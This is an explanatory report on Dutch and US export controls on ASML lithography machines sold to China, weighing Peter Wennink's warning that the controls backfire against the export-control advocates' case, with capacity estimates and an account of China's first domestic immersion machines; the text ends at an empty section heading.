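# Peter Wennink, US export-control advocates and the question of whether lithography controls backfire

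## The machines, the restrictions and what Wennink said

ASML, a Dutch company based in Veldhoven, makes the machines that chipmakers use to print circuits onto silicon. Since 2019 the Dutch government, under pressure from Washington, has limited which of those machines the company may sell to China. Peter Wennink, who ran ASML for ten years until April 2024, argued repeatedly that the limits would push China to build its own machines and would hurt the Western firms that had been supplying it. The US officials, legislators and analysts who favour tight limits (export-control advocates, or "hawks" to their critics and much of the press) held that there was no better way to slow China's progress in AI. The two sides argued through interviews, reports and bills rather than in formal debate.

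### Printing a chip with light

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. A light-sensitive coating captures the pattern, chemical steps turn it into part of a circuit, and the chipmaker repeats the cycle dozens of times, one layer on top of another. Finer patterns mean smaller transistors and more of them on each chip. A short formula gives the finest feature that a single exposure can print:

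smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. Immersion DUV machines use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nm (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre) and keep a layer of water between lens and wafer. A lens working in air cannot reach an aperture of 1, but the water allows 1.35, for which the formula gives a smallest feature of about 36 nm. EUV, or extreme ultraviolet, machines use light of 13.5 nm. Their standard aperture is only 0.33, but the much shorter wavelength reduces the smallest feature to about 10 nm. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the beam has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors, which makes the machine very hard to build.

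A chipmaker without EUV can still get below 36 nm by multipatterning, which means exposing one chip layer several times. The chipmaker splits a dense pattern into two or more sparse ones, prints and etches the first, then prints the next in the gaps. Each extra pass takes time and requires more etching and deposition (laying down thin films of material). If the second pattern lands slightly off the first, the chip may not work. Multipatterning therefore depends on overlay, the accuracy with which a machine lines up a new pattern with one already on the wafer, and it tends to lower yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. According to Tom's Hardware's *China vexed at expansion of ASML chip tool export controls*, ASML once acknowledged that its mid-range immersion machines could take SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to 7 nm, 5 nm or even 3 nm in this way, though inefficiently.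 Those last three figures are nodes, which are labels for generations of chip manufacturing. Smaller numbers mean more advanced generations, but they do not measure any particular feature on the chip.

Only ASML sells EUV machines. It also makes most of the sales of immersion DUV machines, though it competes there with Nikon of Japan. A government that wants to keep advanced lithography out of China therefore has to deal mainly with the Dutch government.

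### What governments restricted, and when

The restrictions began with a dispute over one machine. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV system, priced at about $150 million, to a Chinese customer that press reports identified as SMIC. Alper, Sterling and Nellis (2020) reported in *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* that US officials first looked for a way to block the sale outright. US rules covered a foreign-made product only if American components made up more than 25% of its value, and a Commerce Department audit reportedly found that the machine fell short of that. US officials then tried to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo pressed Prime Minister Mark Rutte in June 2019, and Rutte received an intelligence report on the matter during a White House visit on 18 July. The licence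 had lapsed, unused, on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it. A later Reuters story, XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, states that the Dutch never allowed ASML to ship its best EUV tools to Chinese customers, which is correct about deliveries but omits the 2018 licence.

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration issued far broader rules, which aimed to cut off China's ability to manufacture advanced chips, according to Reuters' *Dutch chip equipment maker ASML's CEO questions U.S. export rules on China* (2022). The rules also restricted US citizens from working with Chinese chipmakers. Washington then asked the Netherlands and Japan for similar rules, and reports of a three-way deal emerged at the end of January 2023. Meyer's *Pivotal chipmaking player ASML is about to help the U.S. stymie Chinese* (2023) noted that the details were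 still unknown and that ASML expected the legislation to take time.

The Dutch part became public on 8 March 2023, when the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced controls on the "most advanced" immersion DUV machines in a letter to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023). She listed three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as weapons, to avoid long-term strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. She would have preferred an international rule through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, but the Arrangement decides by consensus and Russia is a member. ASML had no official definition of "most advanced" and, in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), took the phrase to mean its NXT:2000i and later models.

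The order took effect on 1 September 2023. The text in the government gazette, Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), sets physical thresholds and names no models. Exporters need a licence to send a listed machine outside the EU if its light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nm. At 193 nm or longer, they need one if the machine can print features of 45 nm or less and has an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. All modern immersion machines can print features that small, but a dry 193 nm machine, which reaches roughly 52 nm, cannot. The overlay limit therefore determines which immersion models need a licence, and those it covers are the ones best suited to multipatterning.

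This is roughly a ban in practice, as many accounts call it, though the law is less strict. *The European front of the war over microchips*, from the Warsaw think tank OSW, predicted that ASML would be unable to get licences for three of its four DUV systems. But Schreinemacher's successor told parliament in February 2024 that the government had granted a few licences for China (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk (Nieuw Sociaal Contract)*, 2024). ASML had still warned Chinese customers not to expect the NXT:2000i and later machines from the start of 2024.

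The restrictions tightened twice before that date. On 17 October 2023 the US published rules that covered some of ASML's less advanced immersion machines when they were going to a limited number of advanced Chinese factories. A 25% threshold had kept the EUV sale outside American law in 2019, but Washington had cut it to zero for these machines unless the exporting country controlled them itself. On 1 January 2024, ASML announced in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, affecting a small number of Chinese customers. Bloomberg's *US pushed ASML to block Chinese sales before deadline* traced the cancelled shipments to a request from Washington, after the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had called the Dutch government. The Dutch minister declined to tell parliament whether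 the Americans had asked.

The exception for countries with their own controls explains the last step in the sequence. Under Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), the Dutch order also covered immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm from 7 September 2024. ASML named the models, NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). It called the change technical, saying it would now apply to The Hague instead of Washington for these licences. The ministry expected nine applications at first and five a year after that. In *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), the Government of the Netherlands stressed case-by-case assessment and denied that the measure was an export ban.

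The ministry has since replaced the technical annex, first from 1 April 2025 (Staatscourant, 2025) and again later that year, so the 2024 thresholds are not the latest text. A bigger change may come from the US Congress, where the proposed MATCH Act would press allies to tighten their controls or face unilateral American ones. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes 'America First' tech*, an article by Ma (2026) in the Chinese state-run Global Times, described the bill as aimed at both the sale and the servicing of immersion DUV machines. The Dutch trade minister told parliament in late November 2026 that the government opposed the bill's reach beyond US borders.

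### Wennink's statements, 2021 to 2026

Wennink's warnings began when EUV was the only lithography technology the Dutch were withholding. At an online industry event in April 2021, reported in Bloomberg's *US-China tech war*, Wennink argued that export controls were the wrong way to manage economic risk. He said China would need a long time to build its own chipmaking equipment but would eventually succeed, and foreign firms would then be shut out of one of the world's largest chip markets. Citing US Commerce Department estimates, he added that other economies would lose "a lot of jobs and a lot of income" if China were closed off.

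Wennink sounded more aggrieved in his interview with the Dutch newspaper NRC on 13 December 2022. Washington was asking for new Dutch rules, and he replied, in Reuters' translation, that "ASML has already sacrificed". Bloomberg's *ASML Chief Pushes Back on Chip Gear Export Restrictions to China* (2022) translates the word as "surrendered", but "sacrificed" fits the context better because he was complaining about who had borne the burden. Van Gerven's *ASML CEO Wennink calls fairness of US export controls into question* explains the technical side of the complaint. Without EUV, SMIC had to rely on multipatterning, which needs advanced etching and deposition tools, and mostly American firms sell those. Wennink also found it contradictory that US companies could sell China chips made with EUV while ASML could not sell it the machines.

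Wennink made his most quoted statement six weeks later, in an interview with Bloomberg on 25 January 2023. He said Chinese chipmakers have to compete with foreign rivals, so they would rather buy the best machines available, but if they cannot, "they will develop them themselves". In the full interview, carried by The Edge Malaysia, he added that this would take time. "The laws of physics in China are the same as here," he said, and more pressure would make the Chinese more likely to "double up their efforts". On ASML's earnings call the same week, he was more relaxed about the company's own prospects. He said that countries that want their own chip factories all need lithography machines, and conceded that the drive for technological sovereignty was, on balance, good for ASML, "but that's a bit selfish".

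In early September 2023, days after the Dutch order took effect, Wennink appeared on the television programme Nieuwsuur and called the complete isolation of China "hopeless". He argued that China has 1.4 billion people, many of them smart, and said "You force them to become very innovative". Asia Financial's *Threat of More Chip Curbs Spurs Warnings on China Innovation* also reports that Wennink expected the existing rules to have little effect on ASML's revenue and was more worried about what Washington might ask for next. Huawei had just released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm chip from SMIC. In *ASML CEO warns against 'compelling China to be innovative'*, Liang and Lin treated the phone as an example of what Wennink was describing. It is a weak example because SMIC made the chip with imported ASML immersion machines, and Wennink's prediction was about Chinese machines.

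Wennink spoke more freely after leaving office. In July 2024 he told the radio station BNR, in remarks that TechSpot quoted, that the discussion about China ran "on the basis of ideology" and not on facts or numbers. Sterling (2024) reported that Wennink said the dispute could last decades and admitted lobbying against overly tight restrictions. Wennink said some people in Washington may have thought of him as a friend of China, but his loyalties were to ASML's customers, suppliers, employees and shareholders. His account is frank but comes from an interested party, though one unusually well placed to judge how hard these machines are to copy.

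By November 2026 Wennink had turned his criticism to Europe. ANP's *Oud-topman Wennink verwijt Europa nalatigheid bij beschermen ASML* (2026) reports a podcast in which he argued that European governments should have used their political weight to tell the Americans that ASML was Europe's and to keep their hands off it. The report describes a maintenance ban as a future threat, which counts against TechSpot's statement that restrictions in April 2024 had already stopped ASML from servicing some machines in China.

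### Three claims, and the case on the other side

Wennink never laid all this out as one argument. It contains three claims, and they can be true or false independently of each other.

The substitution claim is that controls speed up the development of Chinese replacements for Western machines. Beijing had set targets for self-sufficiency before the Dutch withheld anything, so testing the claim means estimating how fast Chinese toolmakers would have moved if ASML had kept selling. Wennink said "ultimately" but gave no date in any of these interviews, which makes his claim hard to refute.

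The cost claim is that Western companies and workers lose sales, jobs and eventually a market. This could be true even if China never builds a competitive machine, and a government might accept the loss for the sake of security. The inconsistency claim is that the controls do not match their stated purpose, given what American firms could still sell to China.

None of the three amounts to backfire by itself, if backfire means that the controls leave the countries imposing them further from their goal than continued sales would have. For that to happen, Chinese substitutes would have to arrive early enough, and be good enough, to outweigh whatever the controls delayed in the meantime. Because of Wennink's own concession, someone who wants to hold China back for ten years can agree with everything he said in the January 2023 interview and still support the controls.

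Advocates of the controls see advanced lithography as the best available chokepoint, a product that a rival needs, cannot readily replace and can buy from only a few suppliers. They argue that withholding it limits how many advanced chips China can make, and so limits its AI and its military, during years that they expect to be decisive. Prominent advocates include the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and which reported in 2021; Sullivan, in the Biden White House; Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank; and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China. Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Moolenaar urged the Trump administration to curb ASML's sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

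"Hawk" is a loose label for people with different goals. Some want to keep particular chips out of Chinese weapons, some want the widest possible American lead in AI, and some want much less trade with China altogether. A five-year delay could satisfy someone concerned about the next few generations of AI models, but it would disappoint anyone hoping to keep China out of advanced chipmaking for good.

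## How lithography limits China's supply of AI chips

Export-control advocates argue that training and running large AI models takes enormous computing power, most of which comes from accelerators, chips that do many calculations in parallel. A competitive accelerator contains tens of billions of tiny transistors, and a factory needs advanced lithography equipment to print them economically. ASML, a Dutch company, supplies nearly all of that equipment. If each of these steps is correct, a government that controls ASML's exports can influence how much AI China can build.

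### The argument in Washington, 2020 to 2022

*Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Brookings, 2020) made an early version of this argument. American, Dutch and Japanese firms held over 90% of the market for chipmaking equipment, which can account for as much as 80% of the cost of a new chip factory. Three friendly governments could therefore make it very hard for anyone else to build one.

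The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) turned the idea into a recommendation in March 2021. It expected controls on AI algorithms to fail because anyone can obtain them, but thought controls on hardware could work. Its *Blueprint for Action* urged the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt "presumptive denial" for EUV and immersion DUV machines bound for China, meaning that officials refuse an export application unless the applicant persuades them to approve it. This went well beyond the EUV restriction then in force, as van Gerven noted in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*.

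The commission wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, a modest goal by later standards. In its draft presidential order, it described controls as a way to slow competitors, "not stop them in their tracks". Under the draft, officials would also have to consider how long a rival would need to develop its own alternative. Wennink made much the same point at an industry event a month later.

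In September 2022, Jake Sullivan told a technology summit that the goal of staying "only a couple of generations ahead" no longer suited the times, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). Unlike the old goal, the new one gave officials no point at which they could stop tightening export controls.

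The October 2022 rules followed three weeks later. Gregory Allen explained their logic in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. Washington had already told Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their best AI chips to China, and critics objected that this would give Chinese chip designers the customers they had always lacked. Allen called that reasoning sound but said it described only half of the policy. The full rules also restricted chip-design software, manufacturing equipment and its components, so even if Chinese designers won Nvidia's old orders, they would have nowhere to get the chips made.

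Allen's answer to the critics would also answer Wennink. If a ban encourages China to develop a substitute, the US can block what China needs to make it, one step further up the supply chain. This works only if every step is blocked, and the October rules left a gap at the equipment step. They covered American-built tools, but no American company makes advanced lithography machines, so the US needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to help close the gap.

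### Wennink's inconsistency charge

Wennink attacked this logic in December 2022, when he complained that American firms could sell China advanced chips but ASML could not sell it the machines. In a fuller copy of the Reuters story that a user posted on Flickr, he added that chips for purely military purposes are usually 10 to 15 years old, and that ASML could still sell China the technology to make them.

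The first half of the charge was partly out of date when he made it. Two months earlier, Washington had banned selling anyone in China chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and also had a connection speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. CSIS explains that the connection-speed condition restricted the ban to chips meant to work together by the thousand in AI data centres, leaving out those in game consoles. American firms could still sell China advanced chips for phones and laptops, many of them made with EUV, but not the accelerators the policy targeted.

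Wennink's complaint fits the 2021 recommendation better. The commission wanted to deny China the machines while asking only that sellers of high-end AI chips certify that buyers would not use them for human rights abuses and report their sales. It feared that sweeping limits on chips would badly damage American industry. Still, selling chips while withholding machines is coherent if the aim is to keep China dependent, which is the aim stated in the title of the Brookings paper. A chip adds a fixed amount of computing power, while a lithography machine can print chips for many years. CNAS (2026), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, makes this argument when it says that controlling the machines "matters more than controlling any specific chip".

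Washington has also changed its policy on chips several times. It tightened the limits in October 2023. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a chip well above the 2022 threshold. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened controls again with a rule on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Controls on lithography machines stayed in place when Washington opened H200 sales, and an ASML executive could fairly ask why.

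Wennink's remark about old military chips is probably true of most weapons, but it doesn't address the stated target of the American rules, which was AI. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* (October 2025) describes the Chinese military's doctrine of "intelligentized" warfare, which relies on heavy computing for sensing and decision-making. The committee cites close to 3,000 AI-related contract notices from the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024. Wennink's remark is a stronger objection to the Dutch government's position, because its minister listed keeping Dutch goods out of weapons as her first aim.

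### Making 7 nm chips without EUV

One weak point in this argument is the assumption that advanced chips require advanced lithography. SMIC was selling 7 nm chips in 2022 without any EUV machines, though making them this way takes more machine time. According to *The Lithography Loophole*, a report by Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and on immersion machines the dozen or so most critical layers each need two, three or four exposures. The report estimates that a Chinese factory uses one and a half to two times as many machine-hours per wafer as TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, does with EUV.

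SMIC's disadvantage is larger at 5 nm. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that its 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's and that its yield may be as low as 20%. If the cost figure is per wafer, the gap per working chip is much wider, because a wafer with a 20% yield produces only a quarter as many good chips as one with an 80% yield. A company that had to compete on price would not make chips this way. SMIC and its main customer, Huawei, have been willing to absorb the cost because they have no other way to get chips this advanced.

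China's 5 nm process is reportedly still under development. A teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor gives a more concrete measure of progress. According to Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, SMIC's N+3 process packs transistors more densely than before but still belongs in the 7 nm class, and the chip is well behind foreign rivals in efficiency. Four years after its first 7 nm chips, SMIC had improved the process without clearly reaching the next node, which is slow for the industry. This is the best evidence that withholding EUV has held China back.

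Chinese chipmakers have also learned to get more out of their existing machines. CNAS (2025) reports that they have enhanced older immersion tools to make chips "uncomfortably close to the cutting edge". In December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted software that could reconfigure such tools for multipatterning, but Fedasiuk and Torres report that Chinese engineers kept developing their own software.

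### Buying ahead of the rules

Chinese companies could do all this because they bought so many machines. The House committee obtained sales data from ASML and four other large toolmakers. China's share of ASML's lithography machine sales, in units, rose as follows.

| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography | 36% | 52% | 64% |
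| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

These percentages overstate China's share of ASML's business because chipmakers elsewhere were buying EUV machines, which cost far more. China accounted for 36% of ASML's revenue in 2024.

Much of the increase looks like stockpiling. The Dutch and American rules arrived in stages over two years, and announcing a restriction months before it takes effect gives buyers a reason to order early. In October 2022, Allen wrote that China was buying equipment far beyond expected demand, like a shopper clearing out a store "before it closes". Buyers also switched models as the rules changed. The committee found that between 2023 and 2024, Chinese orders for the restricted NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero while orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled.

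Sales of dry machines suggest that stockpiling was only part of the reason China bought more lithography equipment. China's share of those sales also rose, from 36% to 64%, even though the Dutch order does not cover dry machines. China was building many factories for ordinary chips in these years and needed machines for them. Some buyers of dry machines may have feared later restrictions, but the faster rise in immersion sales fits stockpiling better.

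It is also hard to tell whether a factory is ordering a machine for ordinary or advanced chips, because the NXT:1980i can print both 28 nm chips for cars and, with multipatterning, 7 nm chips for AI. In testimony to Congress, the Foundation for American Innovation (2025) alleged that Chinese firms buy it for older chips and then stockpile it or divert it to advanced lines. American officials were not strict with SMIC itself. The Commerce Department blacklisted the company in 2020 but presumed denial only for tools needed specifically for chips of 10 nm and below. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker in the committee's data sought 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates; the department approved 110 and denied 22.

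### How many wafers could 90 machines print?

Fedasiuk and Torres try to work out what these purchases mean for AI chips. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines in 2024. Taking China's share as 70%, they arrive at about 90. Most of them belong to the NXT:1980 series, which can process between 275 and 330 wafers an hour. At the lower speed, a machine that never stopped would manage

275 wafers × 24 hours × 365 days ≈ 2.4 million exposures a year.

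The 90 machines together could then make about 217 million. Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that the machines could sustain "several million" 7 nm-class wafers, but they do not show the division behind that figure.

The answer depends on how many immersion exposures each wafer needs. If immersion machines printed only the 12 critical layers, each wafer would need 24 exposures at two per layer, or 48 at four. If they handled all 80 steps and the 12 critical ones took four exposures each, the total would be 68 + 48 = 116. A number near 48 is more plausible, since factories print many of the coarser layers on cheaper dry machines. The last column below assumes that maintenance, product changes, reprinting and waiting reduce output to 60% of the maximum.

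| Immersion exposures per wafer | Wafers a year, running non-stop | Wafers a year, at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 9.0 million | 5.4 million |
| 48 | 4.5 million | 2.7 million |
| 116 | 1.9 million | 1.1 million |

"Several million" is therefore high but not absurd. Two or three million would be safer, though even that assumes all 90 machines are used for 7 nm chips, which they surely are not.

Huawei needs few immersion lithography machines to meet its reported 2026 target of 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do an accelerator's calculations. Roughly 80 large dies of about 650 square millimetres fit on a standard wafer. Even if only 20% of them work, each wafer provides 16 good dies, so Huawei would need 100,000 wafers. At 60% of rated speed, four immersion machines could print them if each wafer needs 48 exposures, and nine could if each needs 116.

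These numbers are rough, and phone processors compete for the same production lines. But even if the numbers were off by a factor of three, the number of immersion machines in China would still not be what limits Huawei's production of AI chips. This is evidence against the view that stopping further sales would soon reduce China's output. Fedasiuk and Torres themselves expect the machines already in China to be enough to meet Huawei's target.

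China is short of advanced manufacturing capacity, which Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call a more immediate constraint than chip design. The shortage probably exists because a 7 nm line needs much more than lithography. The October 2022 rules cut off advanced Chinese factories from a wide range of the American tools that multipatterning requires. Wennink had complained about the extra business for American toolmakers, but that business also left SMIC exposed to American controls. The lack of EUV limits output indirectly, by making each wafer slower to process and more likely to fail.

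### How far behind China's supply is

Estimates of Huawei's output of Ascend AI chips in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The House committee cites a US government assessment of no more than 200,000, press reports of about 250,000, and one analysis that put the number at 800,000. Fedasiuk and Torres use the highest figure but say that most of those chips contained dies that TSMC had made before American sanctions took effect. If so, the high estimate is weak evidence of what SMIC could make.

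The committee expected US companies to produce and deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025. Huawei's output is 1.4% to 5.7% of that number. Its share of computing power is even lower, because many of the American chips were Nvidia Blackwells with two to four times the performance of Huawei's best. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate China's production at 1% to 2% of the US-led supply chain's capacity as of April 2026, which is consistent with these numbers.

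Huawei has grown more confident since then. In September 2026 it brought forward the training version of its next accelerator, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Its head, Eric Xu, said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though Huawei was cautious about the quality of the market data (ServerNews, 2026, *Глава Huawei*, in Russian). In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) expected the two Chinese firms to dominate the country's AI servers. But Huawei can lead the Chinese market simply because Nvidia has retreated from it, so its market share doesn't show how much computing power China has in total.

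Lithography's share of the gap is hard to express as a percentage because an accelerator needs a logic die, high-bandwidth memory (stacks of fast memory chips beside the die) and advanced packaging to join them, and the scarcest of these limits output. The analysis that put 2025 production at 800,000 projected a fall to about 300,000 in 2026 if memory remained the bottleneck. In that case, more or better lithography for logic chips would not raise output until the memory supply improved. Fedasiuk and Torres consider logic the most consequential of the three constraints and the hardest to overcome, and they may be right over a longer period.

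The limits on chip purchases probably explain most of the immediate shortage. Before October 2022, Nvidia made 95% of AI chip sales in China, by one estimate that Allen cites. Chinese companies did not need SMIC to make accelerators, so the lack of EUV machines had little effect on them. The purchase limits made domestic production important, and the lack of EUV has made it slow and expensive to expand. If Washington let Nvidia sell freely again, Chinese AI companies could get much more computing power without new machines from ASML.

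## Whether the controls speed up Chinese lithography

Wennink predicted that Chinese firms would build the machines they could not buy, and people often cite this as a warning that the controls will backfire. The warning combines three claims: that the controls made China want its own lithography machines more, that China will get them sooner as a result, and that the West will end up worse off than if ASML had kept selling. Each claim needs different evidence, and someone can accept the first while rejecting the other two.

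### Who wanted domestic machines, and when

China's government planned to replace foreign chipmaking tools long before anyone withheld them. A 2006 science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. In September 2015, a technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, Beijing's industrial strategy, called for Chinese firms to produce immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. Gregory Allen cites these targets in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (November 2024) as his first answer to critics who blame the controls for China's drive to replace foreign tools.

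China's chipmakers were much less keen on domestic lithography machines, because they wanted machines that worked, and those came from abroad. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) quotes a Chinese executive who said in 2023 that no chipmaker had ever dared to switch on a domestic lithography machine in its factory.

The companies changed their minds because Washington barred American firms in April 2018 from selling chips to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. The following year YMTC, a memory-chip maker, set out to remove American technology from its supply chain, and it and its suppliers had more than 800 people working on this full time. It did so because it feared US controls, though no significant ones applied to it until 2022. American suppliers once provided about half of its equipment, but YMTC is now moving towards factories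 with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

Allen accepts that the controls increased the desire for domestic tools in both government and industry, and he thinks nothing can now reverse it. He writes that if the United States offered to sell China unlimited nuclear submarines, China would buy them, take them apart and keep funding its own shipyards. He admits the comparison is extreme, and it fits Beijing better than it fits a chipmaker, which has to care about cost. But YMTC's reaction suggests that by 2019 even the chipmakers had stopped trusting foreign supply. If so, not restricting lithography after that date would have reassured them less than Wennink implied.

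### Customers gained and help lost

Export controls can speed up Chinese toolmaking or slow it down. They give Chinese toolmakers customers, because a chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to put up with a worse Chinese machine while its maker learns. Toolmakers need those customers because engineers improve a new machine mainly by running real wafers through it in a working factory. But controls can also cut toolmakers off from American help. Until October 2022, Chinese toolmakers could generally buy American components and hire American experts, and rules issued that month largely stopped both. Allen suggests that the controls of 2018–2020 increased demand for Chinese tools without cutting off this help, and that the later ones did cut it off.

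Allen's figures cover the whole chip equipment industry. In 2023 Chinese toolmakers supplied 9.6% by value of the equipment that chipmakers in China bought, though the research firm Bernstein put it at 15%. Allen also totalled research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. It grew very fast from 2015 onwards, both before and after the controls, but the growth rate fell somewhat after 2021. It should have risen if the 2022 rules had set off a boom. He adds that China came to dominate solar-cell equipment and built a formidable electric-car industry even though the United States had restricted neither.

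These figures count against the idea that controls created China's toolmaking industry, but they can't show how fast the industry would have grown without controls. Companies like YMTC reacted to controls they expected, so the years between 2018 and 2022 aren't a reliable baseline. State funding was also rising, and Allen notes that stockpiling of foreign machines may have temporarily taken orders away from Chinese firms. Solar cells and electric cars show that China can advance quickly without controls, but controls could still speed up other industries, and both products are far simpler than a lithography machine.

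The data have a bigger gap for lithography. Allen's eight companies do not include the firms building China's lithography machines, because none of those firms publishes the necessary accounts. They are Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the country's oldest lithography firm, and the toolmakers linked to Huawei.

Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich make the contrary case in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, published by the same think tank in the same month. They argue that American controls have "turbocharged" China's efforts to do without American equipment. Chinese chipmakers replace it with Chinese tools or tools from third countries, even on production lines for ordinary chips, because they worry about what Washington will restrict next. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American toolmakers with an interest in looser rules, paid for the research.

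Later figures support this argument more than Allen's. Chinese tools made up 35% of Chinese factories' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to industry-association data in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Some of that rise probably reflects weaker foreign orders after the stockpiling, but foreign sales would have had to fall by about four-fifths to explain all of it, and they did not fall nearly that much. Chinese toolmakers also sold much more. Naura, the largest of them, took in over four times as much revenue in the first nine months of 2025 as in all of 2020.

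Little of this growth has been in lithography. By 2025, Chinese firms had more than 40% of the home market in etching and deposition but only 18% in lithography, mostly from machines for older chips and for packaging, the step that encloses finished chips. This is consistent with the assessment of Reinsch and colleagues, who thought the four kinds of tool most at risk of replacement were deposition, etching, process control and testing. They describe EUV as "a prime example of the power of export controls", since China can neither buy it elsewhere nor develop it quickly. Their argument therefore supports Wennink on chipmaking tools in general and the advocates on EUV. Immersion DUV falls in between, because ASML has nearly the whole market but the technology is over twenty years old.

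### The first Chinese immersion machines

SMEE, founded in 2002, had a state mandate to build DUV machines but made little progress while Chinese chipmakers could buy from ASML. It produced a prototype of a dry 193 nm machine for 90 nm chips in 2011 and has sold very few since. In late 2023 a shareholder announced online that SMEE had built a machine for 28 nm chips, then quickly deleted the post.

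A newer group of companies has moved faster. US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in September 2020, and Huawei responded by backing domestic toolmakers. SiCarrier, which came out of Huawei, was founded in 2021, and its lithography affiliate, Yuliangsheng, in 2022. By September 2025 SMIC was testing a Yuliangsheng immersion machine. In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making such machines. A day later Potkin (2026) identified the company for Reuters as Shanghai Aishengna, which had absorbed teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The plan was to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

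The best evidence that controls have sped up Chinese lithography is that engineers at companies that grew out of the sanctions on Huawei got further in about four years than SMEE had in twenty. But those sanctions restricted Huawei's supply of chips. The Dutch order on immersion machines took effect only in September 2023, when Yuliangsheng was already about a year old. Aishengna's timing fits the lithography controls better. Its state owners set it up with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in August 2023, five months after the Dutch minister announced the order.

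It isn't clear whether the first machines have reached customers. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (30 July 2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered five. Two days earlier, Potkin had reported that deliveries to SMIC, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory-chip maker CXMT were expected later in the year, and her source thought the machine needed more testing. In August, Tom's Hardware also treated the deliveries as still to come. Either way, the machines are for validation, in which a factory runs trial wafers to test a machine's accuracy, speed and reliability before using it in production.

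The Chinese machine is reportedly suited to making 28 nm chips with single exposures and could reach 7 nm with multipatterning. But Aishengna has published no figures for wafers per hour or for overlay, which multipatterning depends on. The Financial Times compared the Yuliangsheng version with ASML's NXT:1950i, introduced in about 2008.

Shanghai Aishengna assembles China's first domestic immersion DUV machine, but many critical components still come from Japan, and late deliveries from there have kept the 2026 target to about five machines. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026) notes that a factory also needs a light-sensitive coating, and equipment to apply and develop it, before such a machine can print anything. Chinese suppliers have under 1% of the market for the coating that immersion machines use, and Japan's Tokyo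 Electron had 89% of the market for the equipment. If Japan cut off these supplies, Aishengna would be in much the same position as SMIC is with ASML.

Five machines would be less than 4% of the roughly 130 immersion machines ASML expects to ship in 2026. They are also late, since China's 2015 roadmap called for domestic immersion machines before 2025. The controls have not put China ahead of the schedule it set when it could still buy freely, although it might have fallen further behind without them.

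### EUV prototypes

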